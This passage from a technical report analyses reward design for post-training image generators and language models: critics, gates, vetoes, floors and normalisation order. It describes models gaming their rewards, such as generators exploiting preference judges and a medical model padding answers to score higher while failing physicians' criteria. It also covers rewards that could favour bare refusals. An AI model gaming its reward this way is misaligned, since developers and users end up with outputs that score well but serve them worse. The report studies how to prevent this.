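| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than chance. Grounding DINO and ORM mostly gave ties, presumably because a bent racket is still recognisable as a racket. None of the three reward models used in training did much to train the model to avoid broken objects.

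In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) carried out the whole procedure, from pilot to gated run. Most of them work at Arena, a company that ranks image generators by users' votes between pairs of images. They fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from Arena users, making 24 images per prompt. The training method, DiffusionNFT, compares images within a group, much as GRPO does. It then treats high-scoring images as examples to imitate and low-scoring ones as examples to avoid, so it doesn't need to compute the probability of a denoising step.

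Training on a preference judge alone worked poorly. The evaluator, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the trained model's images with the starting model's on 1,000 validation prompts. The best version trained on Arena's judge, a network that had learned from about 5 million votes, won 50.7% of the comparisons, and the best version trained on PickScore won 46.1%. In both runs, the images increasingly left out things the prompt had asked for. Ban and colleagues then added a checklist score for requested content and another score that discouraged unrequested additions on prompts that called for strict adherence. The win rates rose to 64.2% with Arena's judge and 58.1% with PickScore.

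They audited 205 failures of the best model from this stage and found two recurring defects. One was garbled or unrequested lettering, such as nonsense strings on a napkin when the prompt hadn't asked for any text. The other was a drift towards photorealism. When a prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the starting model kept the style, but the trained model made the scene look more like a photograph.

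Ban and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 205 cases. They count 204 clear losses to the starting model among the validation prompts, so the two sets probably overlap heavily. The same stage of training produced no clear pattern of exploitation on a second generator, Ideogram 4, and they added no detectors for it.

### Which defects to gate

A defect suits a gate only if it is too serious to trade for quality and people mostly agree on whether an image has it. Unrequested nonsense lettering meets both conditions, whereas the oversaturated colours of the HPS run are a matter of degree.

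Mistakes in requested lettering are less clear-cut. A shop sign with one wrong letter is better than an unreadable one, but a gate would treat them alike. Ban and colleagues found that training could badly damage Ideogram 4's lettering, so they used a graded reward. Half of it depended on whether the requested phrase appeared exactly, 30% on how closely the lettering resembled the phrase, and 20% on how many of the phrase's words appeared anywhere in the image. They also graded missing content by the share of checklist questions an image satisfied, with an average of 18 questions per prompt.

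Each additional gate also wrongly rejects some defect-free images. If five critics each reject 5% of these images, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject about 23%. A developer with a long list of defects may do better to gate only the worst few and penalise the rest.

### Making a critic from a question

A multimodal language model can answer questions about an image, so it can serve as a critic without retraining. ArtifactReward combines an open model of this kind, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a carefully worded question. The researchers improved the wording using about 200 generated images, some with artifacts and some without.

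They started with a short question about whether the image contained artifacts that looked unrealistic. In each round, the program collected images that the critic had misjudged, and a language model diagnosed what was wrong with the question and proposed new versions. The program scored each version by how much probability the critic then gave to the correct labels, and kept the best ones for the next round. One of the resulting questions mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The critic's score is the probability of answering "no", relative to "yes":

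$$\text{ArtifactReward} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

The critic ranked 80% of the 202 pairs correctly, counting a tie as half, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best of the existing judges. The paper doesn't state whether these pairs were separate from the images used to improve the question, so the 80% may be too high.

Accuracy on pairs is also a poor predictor of how a critic would perform in a gate, which compares each image's score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a critic gives the sound image 0.9 and the defective one 0.7 in one pair, and 0.4 and 0.2 in another. It ranks both pairs correctly, but a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the defective image in the first pair and reject the sound image in the second.

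The researchers used ArtifactReward as an added reward, not as a gate, but give no formula for combining it with the judges' scores. On WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates images, adding ArtifactReward raised the realism score of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro trained on HPS from 0.452 to 0.576 and lowered its aesthetic score from 0.612 to 0.547. Realism also improved with every other judge or combination they tried, by 0.06 to 0.15. For the 7-billion-parameter version, training on HPS alone lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.661.

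These gains are large for a critic built from 200 images, although they were measured by another model's ratings. They are only indirect evidence about gates, because the critic's reward is added to the judge's score, and a high enough score can outweigh it. The experiments don't test whether giving no credit to broken images would have worked better.

Asking for a yes or a no seems to work better than asking the same kind of model for a quality score. In a presentation for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Huang, Wu and colleagues report that answers to specific questions gave a more accurate reward. They also found that a model told to verify an image tends to confirm that it is fine, whereas a model told to reflect on it looks for mismatches. If this carries over to critics, the wording of a question could affect how many defects the critic misses, and a developer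 can test several wordings on labelled images before training starts. A developer can also keep retraining the critic alongside the generator, as in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, with reference images as the examples of good output.

### Defects that need a comparison

Garbled text can be seen in a single image. Ban and colleagues detect it by asking the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B a yes-or-no question: is the image free of garbled, misspelled or meaningless lettering, and of text repeated many times by mistake?

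Drift towards photorealism is harder to judge from one image, because an illustration can have realistic light and texture and there is no obvious point at which it has too much of either. Ban and colleagues therefore used the frozen starting model to generate a second image from the same prompt. The detector judges which image is more photorealistic, or whether they are the same. It runs on each pair in both orders, because models of this kind can favour an image for its position. The trained model's image fails if it is the more photorealistic.

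The comparison reduces a matter of degree to a yes or no. A detector of this kind can't catch a fault that the starting model has to the same extent. It also treats a slight, harmless shift the same as a complete change of style, unless it classifies the two images as the same.

### Deciding when a detector applies

A more photographic image is a failure if the user requested a cartoon, but not if they requested a photograph. Before training, Ban and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to identify which defects would conflict with what the user wanted in each prompt. During training, a detector could cancel an image's positive credit from the preference judge only if that detector applied to the prompt. The text detector applied to every image, so this check mattered mainly for the photorealism detector, which ran only when the prompt specified a non-photographic style and an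 image from the starting model was available.

Ban and colleagues also trained versions without the check, so a detector could cancel credit on any prompt. The table gives each model's win rate against the starting model. GPT-5.4 served as a second evaluation model.

| Preference judge in training | Evaluation model | Detectors everywhere | Detectors only where they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.9% | 63.5% |
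| Arena's judge | GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| PickScore | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 57.1% |
| PickScore | GPT-5.4 | 55.2% | 58.5% |

With Arena's judge, applying the detectors everywhere removed more than half of the model's advantage over the starting model. With PickScore, it made almost no difference in Gemini's ratings and a modest one in GPT-5.4's. Ban and colleagues don't explain why the two judges differ. For Arena's judge, the 95% confidence intervals under Gemini's ratings are 53.3% to 58.6% without the check and 60.9% to 66.0% with it. They don't overlap, so the choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain the drop. But each result comes from a single training run, and the intervals don't account for variation between runs.

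The prompt labels can also be wrong. Two of the paper's authors checked 400 prompts for a related label, which marks those that call for strict adherence, and agreed with the classifier on 89.5% of them. That check didn't cover the labels that switch detectors on and off. If the classifier wrongly labels photorealism as acceptable for a cartoon prompt, every photographic image for that prompt will pass, however accurate the detector is.

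Even with the check, the detectors did not raise the overall win rate, which was 63.5% with them and 64.2% in the earlier stage without them. Clean lettering accounted for 9% of the wins with detectors, up from 3%, so the text detector probably had some of its intended effect. But clear losses to the starting model also rose, from 204 to 234.

### Critics that locate the defect

*Where, What, Why, and Importance* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to show where each defect is and how serious it is, which a yes-or-no critic can't do. In this approach, called Structured Defect Grounding, the critic draws a box around the affected area, gives the defect a type and a short explanation, and scores its importance from 1 to 100. The type is either "artifact", for a visual fault such as fused fingers, or "misalignment", for a mismatch with the prompt.

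To train it, 112 annotators spent about 1,085 hours marking defects in roughly 30,000 images from four recent generators. A quarter of the images had no defects, and about 59% had at least one artifact. A gate that rejected every image with an artifact would therefore reject most of what these generators produce.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to reproduce the annotations and then trained it further with GRPO. They tested both versions on 1,151 images, along with two commercial models and 16 people who had not worked on the original annotations. In the table, a false block is an image in which the critic reports an artifact but the original annotators marked none. The false-pass rates are estimates calculated from the paper's scores, assuming that artifacts are as common in the test images as in the whole dataset. Box agreement is an F1 score,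 which falls with both missed and spurious boxes. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the annotators' box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

| Critic | False blocks | False passes (estimated) | Box agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 5% | 0.035 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92% | 4% | 0.200 |
| Structured Defect Grounding, before GRPO | 30% | 23% | 0.255 |
| Structured Defect Grounding, after GRPO | 44% | 18% | 0.263 |
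| New human annotators | 23% | 24% | 0.278 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had no training for this task, reported an artifact in almost every image, so they would be nearly useless as gates. The trained critic came fairly close to the new annotators, but those annotators often disagreed with the original ones about whether an image had an artifact. "Contains an artifact" is apparently too vague a criterion for a gate. A narrower question, such as whether a hand has the wrong number of fingers, should produce more agreement.

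GRPO made the critic miss fewer artifacts but reject more clean images, probably because of the reward. The part of the reward that scored how well the critic located defects penalized it by 0.8 for finding nothing in a defective image, but by only 0.3 for reporting a defect in a clean one.

In their own training runs on the generator FLUX.1-dev, Zhang and colleagues used the critic to apply a weighted penalty only to the affected parts of the image. One of their five measures was the probability, according to a fake-image detector, that the pictures were real. It was 0.211 for the starting model, 0.149 after training on the judge alone and 0.228 with the penalty added. Only one of the three penalty settings they tried improved all five measures at least slightly.

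A developer could build a gate from the importance scores by rejecting only images with a defect that scores 70 or more, which the scoring guide describes as clearly visible at normal viewing distance. The boundary would be rough. Gemini 3 Pro assigned the scores in the training data, and when people checked 500 of the defects on a five-level version of the scale, they chose the same level as Gemini for 65% and were within one level for 97%.

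### Choosing the threshold

Most critics give a score, so the developer has to choose the threshold at which the gate rejects an image. The false-pass rate is the share of defective images that the critic accepts, and the false-block rate is the share of sound images that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false-pass rate but raises the false-block rate. Zhang and colleagues tested ImageDoctor, an older critic that marks suspicious areas on a heatmap, at two thresholds. It missed 6% of the images with artifacts at the strict threshold and 24% at the lenient one.

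Suppose a model makes 1,000 images, of which 100 are defective, and the developer can choose between these two thresholds:

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate | 5% | 30% |
| False-block rate | 20% | 2% |
| Defective images that pass | 5 | 30 |
| Sound images rejected | 180 | 18 |
| All images that pass | 725 | 912 |
| Defective share of those that pass | 0.7% | 3.3% |
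| Sound share of those rejected | 65% | 20% |

In training, a false pass can do more harm than a false block because it can reinforce the defect. This favors the strict threshold, even though about two-thirds of the images it rejects are sound. With groups of 24 images, the strict threshold passes about one defective image in every eight groups, compared with about six for the lenient threshold. The case for a strict threshold is stronger for unsafe content, where a single failure can matter more.

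The share of passed images that still have an artifact also depends on how common artifacts are before filtering. Among 1,000 images like those in Zhang and colleagues' dataset, about 586 would have an artifact. The first version of their critic would pass around 135 of these and 289 of the 414 clean images, so about 32% of the passed images would still have an artifact. If only one image in ten had an artifact before filtering, the same error rates would bring that share down to about 3.5%.

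Developers should measure both rates on images from their own pilot model, because a critic can do worse on unfamiliar images. The Structured Defect Grounding critic missed 30% of the images with artifacts in a dataset not used in its training.

An overall error rate can also hide a pattern in the mistakes. If the strict threshold rejects sound images at random, they still earn 80% of their usual reward on average, and training still favours them over defective ones. But if the 180 rejected images include every watercolour, the model will learn to stop painting watercolours. Likewise, a false-pass rate of 5% could mean that the critic misses occasional malformed hands at random, or that it always misses malformed hands partly hidden by a sleeve, in which case the gate does nothing to discourage them.

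## Writing the gate into the reward

A critic's verdict affects training only through the reward the program gives a failed output. So far in this report, the gate has multiplied the judge's score by 0. Developers also use other rules, and some that look nearly equivalent can push training in opposite directions.

### Four rules for a failed output

As before, $s$ is the judge's score and $d$ is 1 if any critic finds a defect and 0 otherwise, so the gate used so far is $R = (1-d)\,s$. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to train language models on checklists. An answer's base score is the share of checklist items it satisfies. The program multiplies that score by a pass indicator for each rule against a known exploit, so breaking any of these rules makes the reward 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a slightly more lenient test, in which an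 answer gets 0 if it fails any essential item or only partly satisfies two or more.

Another rule gives every failed output a fixed floor $f$:

$$R = (1-d)\,s + d\,f$$

*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training language-model agents to act safely, scores several dimensions of behaviour, such as tool use, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the agent breaks a strict criterion, the whole dimension gets a penalty score.

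A veto cancels positive credit but leaves negative scores alone:

$$R = s - d\,\max(s, 0)$$

Finally, the program can drop failed outputs from the update, so that they have no reward at all.

The table compares these rules on four images for one prompt. It shows the group-relative advantages that follow from each.

| Image | Judge's score | No gate | Multiply by 0 | Floor of −2 | Veto | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
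| Sound | 0.8 | +0.60 | +1.61 | +1.44 | +1.39 | +1.00 |
| Sound | −0.4 | −0.55 | −1.15 | +0.42 | −0.28 | −1.00 |
| Defective | 1.5 | +1.27 | −0.23 | −0.93 | +0.28 | none |
| Defective | −1.2 | −1.32 | −0.23 | −0.93 | −1.39 | none |

Multiplying by 0 raises the worst image's reward from −1.2 to 0, which puts it above a sound image. The veto leaves that score at −1.2, but it still gives the other defective image a reward of 0, which is higher than the sound image's −0.4 and has a positive advantage. Only the floor of −2 puts both sound images above both defective ones.

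If the images that fail the gate are dropped, those that pass are compared only with each other. Their advantages sum to zero, so the update changes which passing images the model is more likely to generate but doesn't consistently push it away from defects.

### Where the floor has to be

The gate should rank every sound output above every defective one. Since all defective outputs get the same reward $f$, this happens exactly when

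$$f < s(x) \quad \text{for every feasible output } x$$

The floor $f$ must therefore be lower than the lowest reward any feasible output can earn. If the two are equal, the worst feasible outputs get the same reward as outputs that fail the gate. Multiplying a failed output's reward by 0 sets $f = 0$, so it works only when every feasible reward is positive.

A developer can meet this condition by adding a constant $c$ to every score before multiplying. In the original units, this is the same as a floor of $-c$. *CARE* meets it because its rules against exploits also count as checklist items, so any answer that passes them all has a base score above 0.

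The error can be harder to see when a reward has several terms. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes this problem in robot control, where the program scales down the whole reward when the robot violates a constraint. The scaling shrinks penalties as well as rewards. If the factor is one half, a penalty of −2 for jerky movement becomes −1, so the robot is penalized less for jerky movement during a violation. To fix this, the paper makes every term non-negative, which also keeps the total from going below zero.

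Preference judges often have no lowest score, so no fixed floor is certain to be low enough. One option is to set the floor for each group, a little below its lowest-scoring sound output. If three sound images score 6, 7 and 8, a defective one would get 5, and the advantages would be −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 for the sound images and −1.34 for the defective one. A floor of −91 would also rank them correctly but, like the very large penalty earlier, would leave almost no difference between the sound images' advantages.

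### Bounding the score before the gate

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, solved the problem of the missing lower limit by squeezing the score into a fixed range. Their method for language models is called Constrained Generative Policy Optimization. Each prompt has a baseline answer $\bar a$, and the program scores a new answer $a$ by comparison with it:

$$R_{\text{calib}}(a) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(\bar a)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

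Here $r$ is the preference judge's raw score. The result lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the chance that a person would prefer the new answer to the baseline. An answer that fails any critic gets 0. Because $\sigma$ is always above 0, every answer that passes gets a higher reward than one that fails, whatever scale the preference judge uses. But the difference can be tiny. A passing answer that scores 5 points below the baseline gets 0.007, so training hardly distinguishes it from a failure.

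The main version of the method also multiplies the reward by a factor that falls to 0 as an answer's probability rises too far above its probability under the starting model. An answer past that limit gets a reward of 0, the same as a failed answer, even if it passes every critic.

Xu and colleagues used five critics, which they call judges, and applied only the relevant ones to each type of task. The critics checked mathematical answers and computer code for correctness, adherence to precise instructions, factual accuracy, safety, and needless refusals. The paper tests three ways of using the verdicts:

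- **Zero reward.** Failed answers get 0, and the program then subtracts the average reward. Rewards of 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0 become +0.5, +0.1, −0.3 and −0.3, so training moves away from the failures.
- **Rejected example.** The program pairs the highest-scoring answer that passed with the lowest-scoring one that failed, and trains the model to prefer the first.
- **Drop.** The program discards failures and trains the model to imitate the best remaining answer.

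Dropping failed answers can reduce failures here because every imitated answer has a positive weight. Making those answers more likely leaves less probability for everything else, including the failures. Group-relative advantages don't have this effect because they add up to zero.

The researchers trained Llama 3.0 70B on a mixture of chat, mathematics, programming and safety tasks. For comparison, they also trained it with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, using one combined preference judge and no critics. In the table, MATH contains competition mathematics problems, HumanEval and MBPP test programming, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and Arena-Hard contains difficult chat prompts.

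| Benchmark | PPO, no critics | Zero reward | Rejected example | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| HumanEval, no worked examples | 0.006 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| MBPP, no worked examples | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| IFEval | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Arena-Hard | 24.3 | 31.2 | 16.8 | 36.8 |

The PPO-trained model's programming scores fell almost to zero, but when the prompt included four worked examples, it scored 0.66 on HumanEval and 0.62 on MBPP. It could probably still program, and its scores may have fallen because it presented its code differently.

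The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of the critics, since the preference judges also differed. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the zero-reward run without critics. Programming scores on prompts with no worked examples also dropped sharply in this run, after about 180 of the 600 training steps. This is much better evidence than the PPO comparison that the critics prevented the collapse.

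Giving failed answers zero reward did best on mathematics and programming, while dropping them did best on chat. But each treatment was paired with a different training algorithm, so the results don't show whether the treatment or the algorithm made the difference. The paper also proves that, under a few assumptions, giving failed answers zero reward shrinks their share towards zero as training continues. The proof covers a simpler version without the factor that limits drift.

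### Gating before or after normalisation

A program can apply the gate either to the raw scores, before GRPO normalises them within the group, or to the advantages afterwards. Switching from one to the other can reverse the direction of training.

In the earlier example of the two pianists, gating the raw scores gave the picture with six fingers an advantage of −1 and the sound one +1. If the program normalises before gating, the defective picture starts with +1 and the sound one with −1. Multiplying the defective picture's advantage by 0, or vetoing it, changes that advantage to 0 and leaves the sound picture at −1. Training then does nothing to discourage the six-fingered hand and moves the model away from the sound picture. If the program subtracts the mean again, the defective picture gets +0.5 and the sound one −0.5, so training favours the defect.

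This is the sign error again, even though the judge's raw scores were all positive. Normalised scores are centred on zero, so some are always negative unless they are all equal. To gate them, a developer needs a floor on the normalised scale. In a group of $G$ outputs, no normalised score can fall below $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is about −4.8 for a group of 24. A floor just below that value would meet the rule for any judge, provided the program centres the rewards again afterwards. Gating the raw scores is usually simpler.

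Training on several rewards also requires choosing whether to combine them before or after normalisation. *APE* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite prompts for image generators, describes both options. The first combines the rewards and normalises the total. The second normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results with chosen weights and then normalises again over the batch. Separate normalisation prevents a reward with large values from dominating the others.

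But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, as *Pref-GRPO* (2025) also shows for image generators, and this is especially awkward for a yes-or-no detector. If a developer adds the detector's verdict as a separate reward and normalises it, the gap between a pass and a failure becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $p$ is the share of images that fail. The gap is 2 when half the images fail, 3.3 when a tenth fail and 10 when one in a hundred does. As the model learns to avoid the defect, each remaining failure therefore costs more. So does each false block, which may by then be a large part of what the detector reports.

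### Arena's veto

Ban and colleagues compared a veto with an added reward in their training of FLUX.2-dev. They normalised the preference score, the checklist score for requested content (faithfulness) and the score for avoiding unrequested additions separately, each over a batch of 1,152 images. Call the results $z_{\text{pref}}$, $z_{\text{faith}}$ and $z_{\text{constr}}$. Let $v$ be 1 if at least one applicable detector finds its defect, and 0 otherwise. The veto changes only the preference score:

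$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}}, 0)$$

The reward is then

$$R = \bar z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\,z_{\text{constr}}$$

where $g$ is 1 for prompts that call for strict adherence and 0 for the rest. The program next subtracts the average reward for the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation over the batch.

The formula normalises, gates and then subtracts the mean, the same order that failed in the pianist example. Normalising over the whole batch reduces the damage but doesn't remove the problem. A preference score of 0 now means average for the batch, so a vetoed image can get as much preference credit as an average one. If a sound image scores −0.6 and a defective image for the same prompt scores +0.9, the veto sets the defective image's score to 0. This cuts its lead from 1.5 to 0.6, but training still favours it.

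The argument for a veto is that it gives no reward for passing. Ban and colleagues argue that if the model were rewarded for satisfying the detectors, the detectors would become new targets to exploit. When training compares outputs for the same prompt, however, a bonus for passing is no more exploitable than an equal deduction for failing. Adding 1 to the reward of every image that passes has the same effect as subtracting 1 from the reward of every image that fails, because the two schemes differ by a constant that disappears when the group's mean is subtracted.

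The added reward and the veto differ mainly in how much an image gains by passing. With an added reward, every image gains the same amount, so even a dull picture gets the full bonus if it has no lettering. With the veto, the gain is $\max(z_{\text{pref}}, 0)$. An image with a preference score of 2 gains 2 by passing, while a below-average image gains nothing.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, derive a similar contrast for language models that write overlong answers. They compare adding a score for brevity, $S$, to the task reward $T$ with multiplying the two. After subtracting the group's mean, the product becomes

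$$TS - \mathbb{E}[TS] = T(S-\mu_S) + \mu_S(T-\mu_T) - \operatorname{Cov}(T,S)$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the means of the two scores. In the first term, the effect of brevity is proportional to the task reward, so a useless short answer gains little from being short. Under addition, the corresponding term is $\lambda(S-\mu_S)$, with a fixed weight $\lambda$. In their experiments, adding the brevity score damaged task performance at every weight they tried, while multiplying did not. Their analysis assumes that $T$ lies between 0 and 1. If $T$ were negative, the first term would favour long answers.

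For images, Ban and colleagues trained one version with vetoes and another with an extra reward, weighted at 1, for passing the detectors. The table shows how often each version's images beat the starting model's.

| Preference judge in training | Evaluation model | No detectors | Added reward | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.2% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| Arena's judge | GPT-5.4 | 56.1% | 47.3% | 56.7% |
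| PickScore | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.1% | 41.9% | 57.1% |
| PickScore | GPT-5.4 | 61.1% | 41.1% | 58.5% |

The veto beat the added reward by 9 to 17 percentage points. For Arena's judge and Gemini's ratings, the 95% interval with the added reward was 49.9% to 55.3%, well below the veto's. The result also held on 791 prompts from a separate public benchmark, where the veto version won 56.3% of comparisons and the added-reward version won 46.7%.

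The paper doesn't establish why the added reward did so badly. The detectors may have become optimisation targets, as Ban and colleagues suggest. If the program normalised the added reward like the others, rare failures and false blocks would also have carried very large penalties. The experiment used only one weight for the added reward, so a smaller weight might have done better.

The comparison with no detectors is much less favourable to the veto. With detectors, the win rate was slightly lower in three of the four rows and slightly higher in the other. On the public benchmark, the two versions tied at 56.3%. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 training prompts, the veto raised the win rate from 56.6% to 58.4% in Gemini's ratings but lowered it from 55.5% to 51.0% in GPT-5.4's. These results don't suggest an overall gain, and the main sign that the veto affected its target is still the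 larger share of wins that came from clean lettering.

Even these comparisons are somewhat uncertain. Ban and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best of five checkpoints, which they chose using Gemini's ratings on the same prompts. Small differences could easily come from chance.

Averaging the weights of the models trained with and without detectors gave a clearer improvement. The combined model won 66.0% of comparisons with Arena's judge and 62.6% with PickScore, according to Gemini. Averaging two checkpoints from the veto run alone gave 64.4% and 56.1%. The two original models each had more than 200 clear losses, but only 92 were on the same prompts. So the vetoes seem to have changed the model in a useful way, even though they did not raise its overall win rate.

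On Arena's public leaderboard, where users compare images from different generators, the combined model scored 1202, the version without detectors 1190, and the starting model 1133. The combined model's margin of error was 13 points, so its 12-point lead over the version without detectors is not conclusive. Users did not rate the veto version separately, so there is no direct human test of its effect.

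### When the gate covers only part of the reward

Arena's veto removes preference credit and nothing else. Suppose two images for the same prompt have these normalised scores, and the prompt doesn't call for strict adherence:

| Image | Preference | Faithfulness | Total before veto | Total after veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled lettering | +2.0 | +1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Clean | +0.8 | +0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

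The image with garbled lettering still scores higher because it contains more of the requested content. The veto greatly narrows the gap, but training still reinforces the defect.

Ban and colleagues had found that the preference judge encouraged both defects, so it made sense to remove only the credit they thought was causing them. The faithfulness score still rewards the model for drawing the requested objects correctly, even when the lettering is bad. But if garbled lettering is never acceptable, the developer should gate the total instead, by adding the rewards first and then giving every failed image a value below the lowest total among the images that passed for that prompt.

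*RUBAS* has a similar gap. Breaking a strict criterion lowers the agent's score on one dimension of its behaviour, but the final reward is a weighted average over all dimensions. Suppose two dimensions have equal weight and the penalty score is −1. An agent that breaks a strict criterion in one dimension and scores 1 in the other averages 0, so it ranks above an agent that breaks no strict criterion but scores −0.2 in both.

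### Failure clauses in place of deductions

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a medical study of language models, gives some evidence about what happens when good points can offset a serious fault. A language-model judge checks each answer against a long list of criteria, and the standard reward is a weighted sum over those criteria. A correct decision about emergency care may earn no more than a reminder to stay hydrated, which is far easier to include. A model can therefore miss the important decision and make up the points with extra advice.

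Coverage is an answer's score on detailed criteria of the kind used in training. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether it states an emergency referral clearly. Training Qwen3-4B on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

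The paper's alternative, ProRubric, groups the criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A dimension earns credit only when the answer meets all its criteria:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in dimension $k$, $w_k$ is the dimension's weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. Meeting one criterion now raises the reward only if the answer also meets all the others in the same dimension. If a dimension has four criteria and the model independently meets each of the first three half the time, meeting the fourth adds the dimension's weight to the reward only one time in eight.

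Each dimension also has a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the dimension's credit, such as delaying urgent care. If the fault only deducted points, a response could earn them back by giving more advice, but nothing else in the dimension can restore cancelled credit. The program doesn't calculate this itself. The judge reads a description containing the requirements and the failure clause, then gives one verdict for the dimension, so the gate depends on how reliably the judge follows that description.

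Before training, the researchers edited the starting model's answers to see what each reward would encourage. Editing answers to recommend a needless, high-risk medical test raised the weighted sum by 0.3 points. The same edit lowered the reward by 1.4 points with the original criteria grouped, and by 5.8 points under the full method, ProRubric with its failure clauses.

The training results are less clear about failure clauses:

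| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |

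Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving needless tests a negative weight did not improve appropriateness, but grouping the same criteria recovered almost 9 points. This supports the objection to letting criteria offset each other freely.

Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between the three training runs. Their real effect may be larger, because the researchers removed only sentences with certain explicit wording and some failure conditions remained. But partial credit for each dimension did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and the researchers do not claim that the strict rule is better. Most of the improvement seems to come from no longer scoring every criterion separately.

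ProRubric also left appropriateness well below the starting model's 54.1. The researchers attribute this to the remaining sum across dimensions, which still rewards extra material. The trained model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The single-dimension version casts some doubt on this explanation, because its appropriateness was almost the same even though it had no other dimension to offset a failure.

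## Gating unsafe content without rewarding refusals and empty outputs

Unsafe content is harder to gate than malformed hands. The image that best follows a prompt usually has well-formed hands, so the model has an obvious alternative to the images the gate rejects. But when a user asks for something harmful, the output that follows the request most closely is often the one the gate has to reject, and the model has to learn what to produce instead. Refusals and blank images easily pass a safety critic, so the score given to outputs that pass the gate has to measure usefulness. It also has to separate good safe outputs from poor ones, even when none of them does exactly what the user asked.

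### Four answers to a risky question

Suppose a user asks a language model how thieves steal modern cars. The model might give working instructions, refuse without explanation, describe the common methods in general terms with advice on protecting a car, or reply with a soup recipe. One critic scores each answer for safety and a judge scores it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The developer can add the two scores, with a weight $w$ on safety, or multiply them:

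$$R = w \cdot \text{safety} + \text{helpfulness} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = \text{safety} \times \text{helpfulness}$$

The table gives each answer's reward, with its group-relative advantage in brackets.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum, $w = 0.3$ | Sum, $w = 10$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions | 0 | 1 | 1.0 (+1.15) | 1.0 (−1.73) | 0 (−0.70) |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 (−0.82) | 10.1 (+0.54) | 0.1 (−0.30) |
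| General overview | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 (+0.82) | 10.6 (+0.67) | 0.6 (+1.71) |
| Soup recipe | 1 | 0 | 0.3 (−1.15) | 10.0 (+0.52) | 0 (−0.70) |

Training favours the instructions when safety has a small weight. A large weight moves training away from them, but also reinforces the soup recipe almost as strongly as the useful overview. A very large penalty had the same effect on the defect-free images earlier. Using the product instead reinforces only the overview.

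With a weight of exactly 1, the sum would give the same advantages as the product, because the two rewards would differ by the same constant for all four answers. So a product isn't inherently safer than a sum. It mainly saves the developer from finding the right weight. When every answer in a group is harmful, the product also avoids reinforcing the most helpful one, as a gate does and a penalty doesn't.

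A weakness of the product is that the instructions and the soup recipe tie at 0. If a bare refusal also scored 0 for helpfulness, a group of refusals and harmful answers would give the model no reason to prefer refusing. Such a reward would break the floor condition from the previous section.

### Llama 2's switch

Meta used an early form of this idea for its Llama 2 chat models. It trained separate judges for safety and helpfulness and switched between them. In *Llama 2* (2023), an answer's reward is

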